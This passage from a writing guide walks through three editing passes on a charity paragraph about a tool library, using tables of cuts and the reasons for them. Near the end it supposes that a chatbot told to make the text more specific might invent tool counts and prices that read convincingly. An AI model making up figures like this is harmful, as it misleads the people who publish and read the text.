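| Cut | Reason |
|---|---|
| "more than just a place to borrow equipment" | Nobody had suggested that it was only that |
| "a vibrant hub where neighbours come together to share, learn and grow" | "Vital role in the community" makes the same general claim |
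| "Since opening its doors" | It gives no date, and every library that lends tools has opened |
| "making a meaningful difference to people from all walks of life" | It repeats "vital role" |
| "fosters a sense of connection" | It repeats the claim about community |
| "This isn't just about drills and ladders; it's about people" | It repeats that claim again |
| "its future looks brighter than ever" | It is a forecast with no evidence beyond growing demand |

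The shorter version is still vague. For the second pass, the editor phones the library and asks for its records. Replacing the claims with facts brings the paragraph to 51 words:

> The Harbour Street tool library has 640 tools. It has 310 members, up from 180 a year ago. It charges them £20 a year. It has a tile cutter that costs £90 to buy, and 41 members borrowed it last year. It has a three-week waiting list for the pressure washer.

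| Vague claim | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "a wide range of tools" | 640 tools | Readers can judge the size of the collection |
| "saves them money" | The £20 fee and the £90 tile cutter | Readers can compare the costs |
| "reduces waste" | Cut | The library has no figures on waste |
| "plays a vital role in the community" | 310 members | "Vital" cannot be checked, but membership can |
| "Demand is growing" | The rise from 180 members, and the waiting list | The rise is evidence of growth, and the list shows where demand exceeds supply |

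Now the paragraph is informative but monotonous, because four of its five sentences begin with "It". The third pass varies the constructions and reduces it to 48 words:

> The Harbour Street tool library lends 640 tools to members, who pay £20 a year. Last year 41 of them borrowed the tile cutter, which costs £90 to buy. Membership has risen from 180 to 310 in a year, and the pressure washer has a three-week waiting list.

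| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Joined the number of tools to the fee | Readers learn together what members get and what they pay |
| Opened the second sentence with "Last year" | It breaks the run of sentences beginning with "It" |
| Put the tile cutter's price after its borrowers | The sentence no longer needs "and" to join two separate statements |
| Moved the rise in membership next to the waiting list | Both concern demand |

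A chatbot could have done the first and third passes from the paragraph alone, but it would have needed the library's records for the second. If the volunteer had asked it to "make this more specific", it might have invented the number of tools and the price. The result would have read just as well, so nobody could have found the mistake from the prose alone.

An editor working on one paragraph also cannot tell whether it resembles a thousand others. If every charity used these three passes, their articles might all open with the size of the collection and the annual fee.

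The editor still doesn't know what the paragraph is for. A new member needs the opening hours, which the paragraph leaves out. A council deciding whether to pay for a second branch would want to know how many members could have afforded the tools anyway, but nobody has asked the members.
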